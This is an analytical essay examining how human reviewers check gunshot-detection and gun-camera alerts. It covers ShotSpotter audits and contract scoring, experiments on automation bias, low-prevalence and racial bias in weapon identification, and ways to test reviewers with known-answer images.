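ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire in American cities, has a much longer public record than any camera system. Its maker, SoundThinking, was called ShotSpotter until April 2023. The company sells police departments a service similar to the one ZeroEyes sells schools. Sensors cover an area, software picks out possible gunfire, and the company's own reviewers decide whether to alert the police. ShotSpotter has employed reviewers since 2011, seven years before ZeroEyes existed. Its alerts also go into police databases, so auditors can look up what officers found when they arrived.

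The sensors are microphones on utility poles and light posts. When at least three pick up a gunshot-like sound and locate it, they send a short recording to a review center, according to SoundThinking's *Overview of Community Privacy Protections* (2026). Software classifies the sound, then a reviewer listens to the recording and either sends an alert or dismisses the sound.

The company aims to do all this within 60 seconds. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, gives an average of 43 seconds from sound to alert for 943 alerts in June 2023. This is an average calculated by outsiders, unlike ZeroEyes' "as fast as 3–5 seconds", which is a best case.

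### What the reviewers listen for

Until 2011, local dispatchers and police judged each sound that ShotSpotter detected. Paul Greene, an employee who often testifies for the company, said in a 2013 hearing that it had added reviewers because the system sometimes gave false positives. The system, he said, "doesn't have an ear to listen." The company likes to hire former soldiers and police officers, as ZeroEyes does, but also musicians. New reviewers listen to hundreds of recordings of gunfire, and some training takes place at rifle ranges.

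Garance Burke and Michael Tarm of the Associated Press obtained the reviewers' 19-page manual, which the company had fought in court for more than a year to keep secret. It tells reviewers to consider the cadence of the sound, whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether there is "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind." It also says compelling audio may override all the other characteristics.

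Complete certainty is a far stricter standard than ZeroEyes' "fraction of a doubt", but ShotSpotter's reviewers don't seem to apply it literally. They have a separate category of alert for "probable gunfire", which they wouldn't need if they sent alerts only for sounds they were certain were gunshots. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics expert at Montana State University who read the manual, told the Associated Press that some recordings are just "ping, ping, ping", and "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot."

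### Overruling the software in both directions

Unlike camera reviewers, who can only discard what the software has flagged, ShotSpotter reviewers can also send an alert for a sound that the software classified as harmless. In a Chicago murder case from 2020, the software classified a noise as a firecracker with 98 percent confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabeled it as a gunshot. Prosecutors used ShotSpotter data in charging Michael Williams, who spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. The reviewer may still have been right about the sound, since a man had been shot.

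The company said in 2021 that its reviewers agreed with the software more than 90 percent of the time. It didn't say which way the disagreements went, which determines whether review adds or removes alerts. Suppose the software classifies 400 of 1,000 sounds as gunfire, and reviewers reverse 100 of the 1,000 classifications. The police receive 300 alerts if every reversal removes a false alarm, but 500 if every reversal relabels a harmless sound as gunfire.

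We also can't tell from the 10 percent figure who was right. Tom Chittum, a SoundThinking vice president, told the Associated Press that data from millions of incidents prove that human review adds accuracy. But Max (2023), in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, called the combined method of algorithm and examiners untested. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, said he didn't know whether the software and reviewer together would do better than the software alone. In a study he co-wrote, every human listener did worse than software at identifying voices. Telling gunshots from fireworks is a different task, so that result doesn't show that the reviewers reduce accuracy, but it is a reason to test them.

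### How the company gets to 97 percent

ShotSpotter claims 97 percent accuracy and a 0.5 percent false positive rate, figures "derived directly from police department reporting". *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which ShotSpotter commissioned from Edgeworth Analytics, covers about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021. It puts accuracy at 97.69 percent and the false positive rate at 0.36 percent, or about 2,400 alerts.

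An alert counts as a false positive only if a customer reports a possible error and ShotSpotter then agrees that no gunfire occurred. If officers search a street corner and find nothing, the alert counts as correct unless someone reports an error. Even an officer who suspects a firework usually can't prove it. Missed shootings are easier to report, because police often have a victim or a witness. The method will therefore tend to undercount false alarms more than missed shootings.

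Edgeworth checked whether customers who rarely report errors were distorting the result. Removing the bottom tenth of customers by reporting rate lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But this test compares customers only with one another, so it would miss underreporting common to all of them. If every police department reported only one of every 20 false alerts, the true false positive rate would be about 7 percent instead of 0.36 percent.

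New York's records suggest that underreporting is substantial. In June 2023, the city's police classified 47 of 940 alerts, or 5 percent, as unfounded, meaning they decided the sound was something other than gunfire, such as firecrackers. That is about 14 times the rate in the Edgeworth audit. One month in one city, just before the Fourth of July, may not be typical. Still, the 47 include only alerts that police determined were false, and officers reached no conclusion about most of the others.

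### What the police found

Auditors usually call an alert "confirmed" when police find evidence of a shooting. Reviewers also confirm alerts, so *substantiated* is a clearer word for the police finding.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers the largest number of alerts. The office looked up the outcome code for every alert that led to a police dispatch over 17 months. It counted codes that probably indicated a gun crime, including all homicides.

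In New York, the comptroller's auditors compared alerts with the police department's tracking report for eight months in 2022 and 2023. The department counts an alert as a confirmed shooting if officers recover a gun, ballistic evidence or video, if there is a victim, an eyewitness or an arrest, or if someone calls 911 to report a shooting. The share of alerts confirmed as shootings ranged from 8 to 20 percent. The auditors chose the months by judgment and say the results can't be projected to other periods.

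Fayetteville, North Carolina, commissioned a study from Duke University's law school. In *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, Gettleman and Kendall (2025) used the records that officers fill in after each alert. They counted an alert if any of about 20 fields showed evidence, a witness, a victim, an arrest or a case report.

| City and period | Alerts | Substantiated | What counted |
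|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 | 4,556 (9.1%) | Outcome coded as a likely gun crime |
| New York, June 2023 | 940 | 122 (13%) | Physical evidence, video, victim, eyewitness, arrest or 911 call |
| Fayetteville, September 2023 to March 2025 | 975 | 320 (33%) | Any evidence, witness, victim, arrest or report |

The Chicago figure is probably a little low. About 8,300 of the alerts had no recorded outcome, and leaving them out raises the share to 10.9 percent. The inspector general also counted nearly 8,400 records that the dispatch system had tagged as duplicates. Because the two groups are so close in size, they may be mostly the same records, in which case 10.9 percent is the better figure.

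New York's definition is generous in one respect, because a 911 caller can mistake the same firework for a gunshot. Callers had reported 89 of the 122 substantiated shootings. For the other 33, about 3.5 percent of all alerts, police had a ShotSpotter alert but no 911 call.

In Fayetteville too, police substantiated a larger share of the alerts that came with a 911 call (67 percent of 204) than of those that didn't (24 percent of 771). Many of the alerts without a call were for only a few rounds or for "probable gunfire", and these led to evidence or victims less often. Gettleman and Kendall suggest that the city could give lower priority to single-shot alerts without a call.

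A study of Cleveland is more favorable. Signal Cleveland reports that two Cleveland State University researchers examined alerts from November 2020 to April 2025 and found the technology largely accurate, although the extra urgent dispatches strained a police department short of officers.

Some other measures, such as arrest rates, are of little use for judging the reviewers. According to TribLive, Pittsburgh's controller found that fewer than 1 percent of alerts there led to arrests. But a shooter can leave before the police arrive even when the reviewer was right.

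### A contract that counts only missed shots

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to score at least 90 percent on this formula:

published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + false negatives)

Missed shootings are those the sensors didn't detect. False negatives are shootings the sensors detected but a reviewer or the software wrongly dismissed. False alarms raise the score because they add to the number of published alerts.

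In February 2022, ShotSpotter published 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, so its score was 105 divided by 135, or 78 percent. If it had sent another 165 alerts that month, all for fireworks, its score would have been 270 divided by 300, exactly the required 90 percent. If the company falls short in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, it owes the city a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* describes this scoring method as a significant incentive to over-report. There's no evidence that the company has over-reported to raise its score, but a reviewer's employer shouldn't be able to gain from doing so.

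In its reply to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) cited the 90 percent requirement to support calling ShotSpotter "incredibly accurate." But the requirement's formula is meant to measure how much gunfire the system catches, and a system can catch nearly all gunfire even if most of its alerts are false.

The same data include wrongful rejections, which are rarely reported. In 2022, ShotSpotter published 1,518 alerts in Manhattan and wrongly dismissed 57 shootings that its sensors had detected. The police knew about those 57 from other sources, so a fairer comparison is with the alerts that police substantiated, not with all alerts. If police substantiated 13 percent of the Manhattan alerts, as they did citywide the following June, there were about 197 such alerts, and ShotSpotter dismissed more than one in five of the known shootings it detected. If every published alert was real, it dismissed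 about 4 percent of the gunfire. The one-in-five figure is a rough estimate, and the software made some of the 57 dismissals without a reviewer.

The July 2022 results also hint at the trade-off between missed guns and false alarms. The auditors picked that month because it had the lowest contract score, and it had the highest share of substantiated alerts of the eight months, 20 percent. That month in Manhattan, ShotSpotter sent its fewest alerts of the year and wrongly dismissed the most shootings, 11. Reviewers may have been stricter around the Fourth of July because they expected fireworks. The pattern could also be chance, or July may have had more shootings that left evidence.

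### Gunfire that leaves no trace

ShotSpotter's defenders mainly argue, correctly, that a real gunshot can leave no casing, victim or witness. A revolver doesn't eject its casings, a bullet can land in a yard that nobody searches, and witnesses may not want to talk to the police. New York's police department told the auditors that later investigation can substantiate an alert that officers closed as unconfirmed, but it doesn't track how often. Gettleman and Kendall agree that their data can't distinguish false alarms from real gunfire that left no evidence.

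SoundThinking also objects, in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, that the inspector general audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and relied on incomplete data. Its *Evaluation of Duke Law Study on Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* points out that the researchers had to use proxies for whether a shooting took place.

The best evidence in ShotSpotter's defense comes from comparing its alerts with 911 calls. In Fayetteville, 17.8 percent of ShotSpotter alerts with no matching 911 call received a police incident number, compared with 18.0 percent of 911 calls about gunfire that had no matching alert. So the low rates are not unique to ShotSpotter. They are probably low partly because real gunfire often leaves nothing to find, and partly because callers and reviewers are both often wrong.

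How much of the gap this explains depends on how often real gunfire leaves evidence that police find. If 97 percent of alerts were real, police would have found evidence for only 11 percent of the real shootings in Chicago, 13 percent in New York and 34 percent in Fayetteville. If half of the alerts were real, the figures would be 22, 26 and 66 percent. The audits don't rule out either set of figures.

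Fayetteville's figures allow a slightly better guess. If every alert that came with a 911 call was real, police find evidence of about 67 percent of the shootings people report. If they found evidence just as often when nobody called, the 24 percent of those alerts they substantiated would mean that only about 35 percent were real. This is probably too low, because people are more likely to call about shootings with many rounds or a victim, which also leave more evidence. If police find evidence half as often when nobody calls, about 70 percent of those alerts were real. For 97 percent to be real, police would have to find evidence a little over a third as often, which is conceivable.

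If nobody can tell whether an alert without evidence was real, it shouldn't be counted as either correct or false. So it would be wrong to call 87 percent of New York's alerts false alarms. ShotSpotter's 97 percent accuracy figure has a similar problem, because the company's method counts alerts without evidence as correct.

SoundThinking makes a similar unsupported inference about the Cleveland study. Because only about 10 percent of alerts there had a matching 911 call, the company says that roughly 90 percent of gunfire would have gone unreported without ShotSpotter. That follows only if nearly every alert was gunfire. If half of the alerts were fireworks, many of those without a 911 call would not be unreported gunfire. Criminologist Eric Piza's team found that police more often classed shots-fired reports as unfounded in areas with gunshot sensors. One possible explanation, he writes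 in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, is that ShotSpotter sometimes mistakes loud noises for gunfire.

Police could answer much of this by firing blanks and setting off fireworks without telling reviewers when, then counting how many of each produced an alert. The test would need fireworks as well as gunfire to measure false alarms and not just missed shots.

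### What carries over to cameras

ZeroEyes' count of true detections, like ShotSpotter's, may include mistakes that nobody reported. But schools have more reason than police to complain about a false alarm, such as a lockdown over a clarinet, so fewer might go uncounted.

A contract like New York's would have the same flaw if a school district signed it. A vendor that pays a penalty for missed guns but not for false alarms has a financial reason to tell its reviewers to confirm doubtful images. Camera vendors could, however, copy the "probable gunfire" label, which shows police that the reviewer was unsure. In Fayetteville, the doubtful alerts were less productive.

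The biggest difference between camera alerts and ShotSpotter alerts is that camera alerts are easier to check afterward. ShotSpotter keeps a recording, but replaying it may not make a listener any surer than the original reviewer. A camera alert usually shows a person holding something, and often someone can find that person and look at the object. In Oviedo and at Kenwood High School, police knew what had happened soon after they arrived. An audit of camera alerts should therefore leave far fewer cases unresolved than the 82 percent in New York, and vendors would find it much harder to claim that a gun was there but nobody found it.

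But the picture also makes a mistake more dangerous for the person in it, because a false camera alert can give officers a description of a particular teenager, while a false gunshot alert sends them only to a location. Gunshot alerts can also cast suspicion on people, though less directly. Chicago's inspector general found that some officers mentioned in their stop reports how many alerts an area generally produced. Those totals include alerts that police never substantiated, so a false alarm can keep making a neighborhood look dangerous after officers have closed the case.

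Guns are also much rarer in front of school cameras than gunfire is near ShotSpotter's sensors, which cities install where shootings are common. Chicago received about 97 alerts a day. To reach the same precision, camera reviewers would have to be better at their task than ShotSpotter's reviewers are at theirs. They may well be, since a clear picture of a rifle is easier to recognize than the sound of a gunshot.

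Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024 and is now changing its plans for a new test of gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. Since the city may also try ZeroEyes, it could require both gunshot-detection and camera vendors to record every flag, every reviewer's decision and what the police found.

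## Experiments on people who check machine alerts

There don't appear to be any published experiments on people checking gun-camera alerts. But researchers have tested airport screeners, radiologists and students on similar tasks. Because the researchers knew what each image contained, they could count how often people confirmed false alarms and how often they rejected correct alerts, figures that camera vendors don't publish.

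### When almost nothing is a gun

In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated baggage images. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets they missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*.

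The effect can be severe when targets are extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs studied players of a baggage-screening game who had to look for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that the players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. On the rough estimate from ZeroEyes' workload, its reviewers see a real gun in about one image in 24,000. That is about 36 times rarer than the game's 0.15 percent cutoff.

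An experiment closer to camera work simulated surveillance with several video feeds. Participants missed about 45 percent of the threats when only two appeared in two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). They had no software to flag suspicious moments, so they probably missed some threats because they were looking at the wrong screen.

Psychologists distinguish *sensitivity*, how well someone can tell targets from other objects, from the *criterion*, how much evidence the person wants before saying "yes". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criteria became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professionals' criteria shifted about as much as novices'. The true effect may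 be smaller, because the largest shifts came from the smaller studies.

A reviewer who has rejected thousands of umbrellas and phones may still be able to recognize a pistol, but may want a clearer picture before confirming it. That leads reviewers to reject more real guns and confirm fewer false alarms. People who keep giving the same answer also sometimes press the button out of habit, before they have finished looking. An "undo" button might let them correct some of those mistakes.

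Unlike baggage screeners, gun reviewers mostly have to classify an object rather than find it, because the software has already drawn a box around it. Caruso and colleagues note that in some classification experiments without feedback, people instead broadened a category as its members became rarer. A reviewer who rarely sees a gun might therefore start to count vaguer shapes as guns. In an experiment on identifying cancerous blood cells, both novices and experts became stricter about calling a cell cancerous when such cells were rare and they received feedback. Without feedback, rarity had no significant effect on either group.

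People who review gun alerts seem to get feedback mainly on the alerts they confirm. A reviewer who confirms an alert for a clarinet will probably hear about it, but one who rejects an alert for a real pistol may never find out. I would guess that this makes reviewers less willing to confirm alerts over time, because the mistakes they learn about are mostly false confirmations.

### What a box or a label does to the person looking

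The closest test of how people check a box drawn on an image comes from airport security. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested 112 professional screeners and analyzed the results of 99. Each screener had 15 seconds per image to look for bombs, guns and knives in 534 X-ray images. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around suspicious areas. It found 75 percent of the bombs and gave false alarms on 7 percent of the images without a bomb.

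In some images the detector framed a harmless item while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. Screeners missed more knives when the detector made this mistake. A gun reviewer could make the same error if the software boxes one student's phone while another student at the edge of the picture is holding a pistol. Automation bias, which we usually expect to cause false confirmations, can therefore also cause a wrongful rejection when the software boxes the wrong thing.

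*The message matters* reports that in mammogram studies, readers miss more cancers when the software fails to mark them than when they work without software. It also reports that wrong marks lead readers to recall more healthy women for further tests.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the experiment with the largest effect, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent.

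These radiologists had good reason to trust the suggestions, since 38 of the 50 were correct. Gun reviewers, however, work with software whose alerts are nearly always false. Huegli and colleagues cite several studies in which people began to ignore an alarm after many false ones, the "cry wolf" effect. A reviewer on a busy shift may therefore show less automation bias than the radiologists did. The principal or dispatcher who receives a confirmed alert is more like the radiologists, because the vendor has told them that the alerts are reliable.

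Automation bias could also return if reviewers see a score along with the box. Every image in the queue is flagged, but a high score, like the one alleged at Kenwood, makes an image stand out. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a similar effect in fingerprint examiners, who were swayed by a computer's ranking of possible matches even when researchers had shuffled it.

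### Whether experts are less easily misled

Evidence on specialists doing their own jobs is more encouraging. Of the experiments collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. The studies that did find bias in experts under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it.

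Many ZeroEyes reviewers are veterans, so an experiment with military cadets is also relevant. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. In rounds where participants could check the answer for themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials.

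This result doesn't show that military training protects people from automation bias. The cadets were right 77 percent of the time in the practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public. With two possible answers, 52 percent is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The cadets were also students, most of whom had presumably never served in combat, and they took the test three years after the public did.

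The cadets hardly distinguished between AI and human advice, but they switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). So what a company tells its reviewers about the software probably affects how often they agree with it, and praising the software could make them miss more of its mistakes.

*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites evidence that people rely more on a computer's mark when it is there from the start than when it appears after they have made a first judgment. A review center could show the picture for a second or two without the software's box and record the reviewer's first answer before adding the box. The reviewer would still know that the software had flagged something, and might not find the object without the box in a wide shot of a crowded hallway.

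### Telling a gun from a tool in half a second

In 2001, the psychologist Keith Payne showed people a Black or a White face, followed by a gun or a hand tool. Participants identified guns faster after a Black face. When hurried, they also mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face, according to *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat*. Experimenters typically hurry participants with a deadline of 450 to 550 milliseconds, according to *The Weapons Identification Task*. Without a deadline, the bias appears in how fast people answer.

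In a related task, participants see a person holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone or wallet, and decide whether to shoot. With a deadline of 630 milliseconds, they shoot unarmed Black people more often than unarmed White people. With 850 milliseconds, they tend instead to take longer to decide against shooting an unarmed Black person than an unarmed White person, according to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*.

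Both deadlines are close to the "under one second" that ZeroEyes gives for verifying an image. Its reviewers can take longer and aren't in danger themselves, so they may not make these errors at the rate found in the experiments. Their images are also much worse than the laboratory photographs, and this could make them rely more on who is holding the object. But if another 220 milliseconds can reduce the bias in people's errors, requiring reviewers to look at each doubtful image for at least three seconds would be an easy precaution.

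Clothing may have a similar effect. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* describes an experiment by Fleming and colleagues in which U.S. military cadets were more likely to classify an object as a gun when a Middle Eastern man in traditional Arabic clothing was holding it. The experiment varied ethnicity and clothing together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The Oviedo student's military costume suggested a gun much more directly.

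These biases can also lead reviewers to reject correct alerts. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, published in 2026, tested about 440 police officers and civilians with Arab and White targets. The clearest difference was for armed men, with participants responding faster and making fewer errors when the man was Arab than when he was White. If reviewers in a review center showed the same pattern, they would reject more alerts about real guns when the person holding the gun was White. A vendor that audited only its false alarms for racial bias would miss these errors.

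Hiding the person's face and skin would remove some of the cues, but it might also remove useful context. Someone who sees only a close-up of hands and a black tube can't see that the boy is standing outside the band room. A center could show reviewers the close-up first and then the whole picture, which would also let it measure how often the wider view changes their minds.

### When two judges are better than one

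A review center makes sense only if people and software together do better than the software alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments on such combinations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

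The average combines opposite effects, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, working with the AI improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 percent accurate at both classifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. People were 81 percent accurate with the birds, and the pair reached 90 percent. With the reviews, people were 55 percent accurate, and the pair reached 69 percent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine.

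Gun review is probably similar to the bird experiment. The software has labeled every flagged image as a gun and is nearly always wrong, so almost anyone who looks carefully should be more accurate. Having software screen the images first also makes sense, because no staff could watch three billion a day. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better than either people or AI alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

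In a 2025 experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-rays before and after seeing an AI's decision. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. At the overall rates, the feedback helps on average if it is right more than about 26 percent of the time (4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8)). If one gun-detection flag in 100 shows a gun, a box that always means "gun" is right only 1 percent of the time. The software is still essential for choosing which images people look at, but showing them its classification of each one may do more harm than good.

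The nearest thing to a measured false confirmation rate comes from baggage inspection in China. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the decisions of inspectors and a detection model on the same 33,819 X-ray images. The model correctly flagged 8,288 images and wrongly flagged 4,952. The inspectors also flagged 479 of the wrongly flagged images (9.7 percent) and cleared 840 of the correctly flagged ones (10.1 percent).

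If a bag counted as suspicious only when both the model and the person flagged it, precision would rise from 63 percent to 94 percent, but a tenth of the prohibited items the model had found would be missed. Camera vendors use the same rule. Huang and colleagues instead propose a rule that favors rejecting bags in places that need strict security, and one that favors clearing them in places with heavy traffic.

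The same error rates would give much lower precision with guns on camera, because guns are much rarer. Among 1,000 flags with 10 guns, reviewers would confirm about 9 guns and 96 false flags, for a precision of about 9 percent. They would remove 894 false alarms and wrongly dismiss one gun. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, that one miss slightly outweighs the false alarms removed, though without the review a school would probably stop reading its 1,000 alerts. Reviewers may well do better, because an object with a box drawn around it on a good camera should be easier to judge than a knife under a laptop. If the inspectors saw the model's results before deciding, the two error rates also include the effect of any automation bias.

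### Small shifts in caution, large shifts in precision

The rarity of real guns and the "cry wolf" effect should make reviewers stricter about passing on alerts, while automation bias, an alarming costume, and the instruction to send anything doubtful should make them more lenient. Hurrying may increase both missed guns and false alarms, because reviewers get less evidence when they look for less time.

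A standard model from psychology shows how much a change in strictness matters. Suppose each image gives the reviewer an amount of evidence for a gun. For gun-free images it follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and for images with guns it follows the same curve with a mean of 3.7. The reviewer confirms any image whose evidence is above a criterion. A criterion of 2.05 gives the error rates in the original worked example, where reviewers confirmed 95 percent of the guns and 2 percent of the false flags. Moving it by half a standard deviation has these results for 1,000 flags with 10 guns:

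| Reviewer | Criterion | Guns confirmed | False flags confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 2.55 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 62% |
| As in the worked example | 2.05 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| More lenient | 1.55 | 9.8 | 59.5 | 14% |

All three reviewers are equally good at telling guns from other objects, but the lenient one confirms 11 times as many false flags as the strict one. The strict one misses about eight times as many guns as the lenient one (1.26 against 0.16, before rounding). The experiments give reasons to expect shifts toward both leniency and strictness, but they don't show how large those shifts are in a review center or whether they cancel out. To find out, someone has to test reviewers on images with known answers.

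### Testing reviewers the way airports do

Airports already test their screeners during ordinary shifts. A system called *threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, a message explains that the threat was fictional. The system also records the share of fictional threats each screener finds. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88 percent of them. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they can screen again.

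The images have to look real, or screeners may learn to spot the test instead of the weapon. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34 percent had a visual flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8 percent for threats inside bags. A camera vendor could avoid pasted images by using its customers' cameras to film people carrying umbrellas, clarinets and replica guns when the building is otherwise empty.

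The airport score measures only the share of threats that screeners find, so someone who flagged every bag would score 100 percent. This flaw would matter even more for gun cameras. A test of gun reviewers therefore also needs images without guns, preferably ones that the software has flagged.

Suppose a vendor mixes 1,000 such gun-free images into the queue over a month, and reviewers confirm 5 of them. The false confirmation rate is 0.5 percent. Because 5 is a small number, chance could have changed the result quite a lot. Wilson's formula gives a 95 percent interval for the true rate:

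(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If reviewers wrongly confirm 5 of 1,000 test images (*p* = 0.005, *n* = 1,000), the 95 percent interval (*z* = 1.96) for their false-confirmation rate runs from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent. If 10 of every 1,000 real flags show guns and reviewers confirm 95 percent of those, then between 44 and 83 percent of the flags they confirm would show guns. With 50 wrong confirmations in 10,000 test images, the interval narrows to between 0.4 and 0.7 percent, and the share of confirmed flags that show guns to between 58 and 71 percent. At the estimated 24,000 flags a day, 10,000 extra images spread over a month would add less than 2 percent to the reviewers' work.

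The vendor could measure wrongful rejections in the same way. If reviewers rejected 10 of 200 test images that showed guns, the rate would be 5 percent, with an interval of about 3 to 9 percent.

The choice of test images can distort the result. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 gun-free images are obvious umbrellas and 50 are as ambiguous as the shadows in Clute. If all five mistakes come from the ambiguous group, reviewers wrongly confirm 10 percent of those images. A vendor could halve its overall error rate just by adding another 1,000 obvious umbrellas. The test should therefore either use the same mix of images that reviewers see in practice or report the error rate for hard images separately.

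Testing may also improve the reviewers' work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for the letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the displays. Adding 50 test trials with feedback, half or all of which contained a T depending on the group, helped the students find more of the Ts in the regular displays without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the test trials. So reviewers tested only with rifles might not get much better at finding pistols.

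*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, though, found that inserting test images was no better at catching cancers than having two people read each scan. Too many test guns could also make reviewers overconfident that the next image shows one. When 98 percent of the bags in a simulated search contained a target, people raised more false alarms, according to a study quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. A gun test would use a far lower percentage, but this is still a reason to keep most of the test images gun-free.

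The system also has to intercept a confirmed test image before it reaches a school or a 911 center. Otherwise, the test could bring armed police to the school.

A center's overall error rate would be much easier to measure than an individual reviewer's. A reviewer who sees 1,000 images a shift, with one gun-free test per 100 images, would see about 170 tests a month. If they wrongly confirmed 0.5 percent of those tests, they would make about one such error every five weeks. A monthly score would therefore depend mostly on luck, and it would take a year or more to identify a reviewer who was twice as error-prone as the rest.

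## Who answers for a false alarm that a person confirmed

A vendor could use tests like these to learn how often its reviewers are wrong, but the people who act on an alert don't see an error rate. A principal gets a picture with a label, a dispatcher may get a phone call, and an officer may get one sentence over the radio. These messages can easily leave out how sure the reviewer was.

Soon after police handcuffed four students at Kenwood High School, Omnilert's spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, explained why the company's monitors had forwarded the image. "Because the image closely resembled a gun being held, it was verified," Mitchell said in *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, a news story reposted by the police union FOP Lodge 4. The monitors had established that the image looked like a gun, but most people would take "verified" to mean that it showed one.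 Mitchell's account also supports the students' allegation that Omnilert staff looked at the image and passed it on.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) says the first officer to arrive was responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". The district's summary does not describe the weapon as only possible. According to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026), the principal later texted colleagues that the school resource officer "had patrol car roll through" and that it was a bag of chips, with four laughing emojis. The students say she was making light of what happened. She may also have thought she had asked for a routine check, in which case her request was turned into something more serious before six police cars arrived.

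### When belief outruns the evidence

Recipients should trust an alert that a reviewer has confirmed more than one nobody has checked. They trust it too much only if they believe it more than the reviewers' measured error rates justify. If *P* is the share of confirmed alerts that show a real gun, and *B* is the average probability of a gun that recipients assign to confirmed alerts, then the excess trust is *B* − *P*.

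In the original worked example, review raised precision, the share of alerts that involve a real gun, from 1 percent to 32 percent. A dispatcher who puts the chance of a gun at 32 percent after review is therefore right, while one who puts it at 90 percent is overconfident by 58 points. If better reviewers raised precision to 91 percent, the 90 percent belief would be justified. So we can't tell just from a principal locking the doors whether the principal gave the alert more credibility than it had earned.

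A school district could measure *B* by asking recipients to write down a probability before they learn the outcome. If alerts are too rare, it could show dispatchers the same images in a drill, telling half the dispatchers that software flagged the object and the other half that a trained analyst verified it. Nobody appears to have published either test. Participants in the West Point experiment switched answers almost twice as often when researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, so the wording probably matters.

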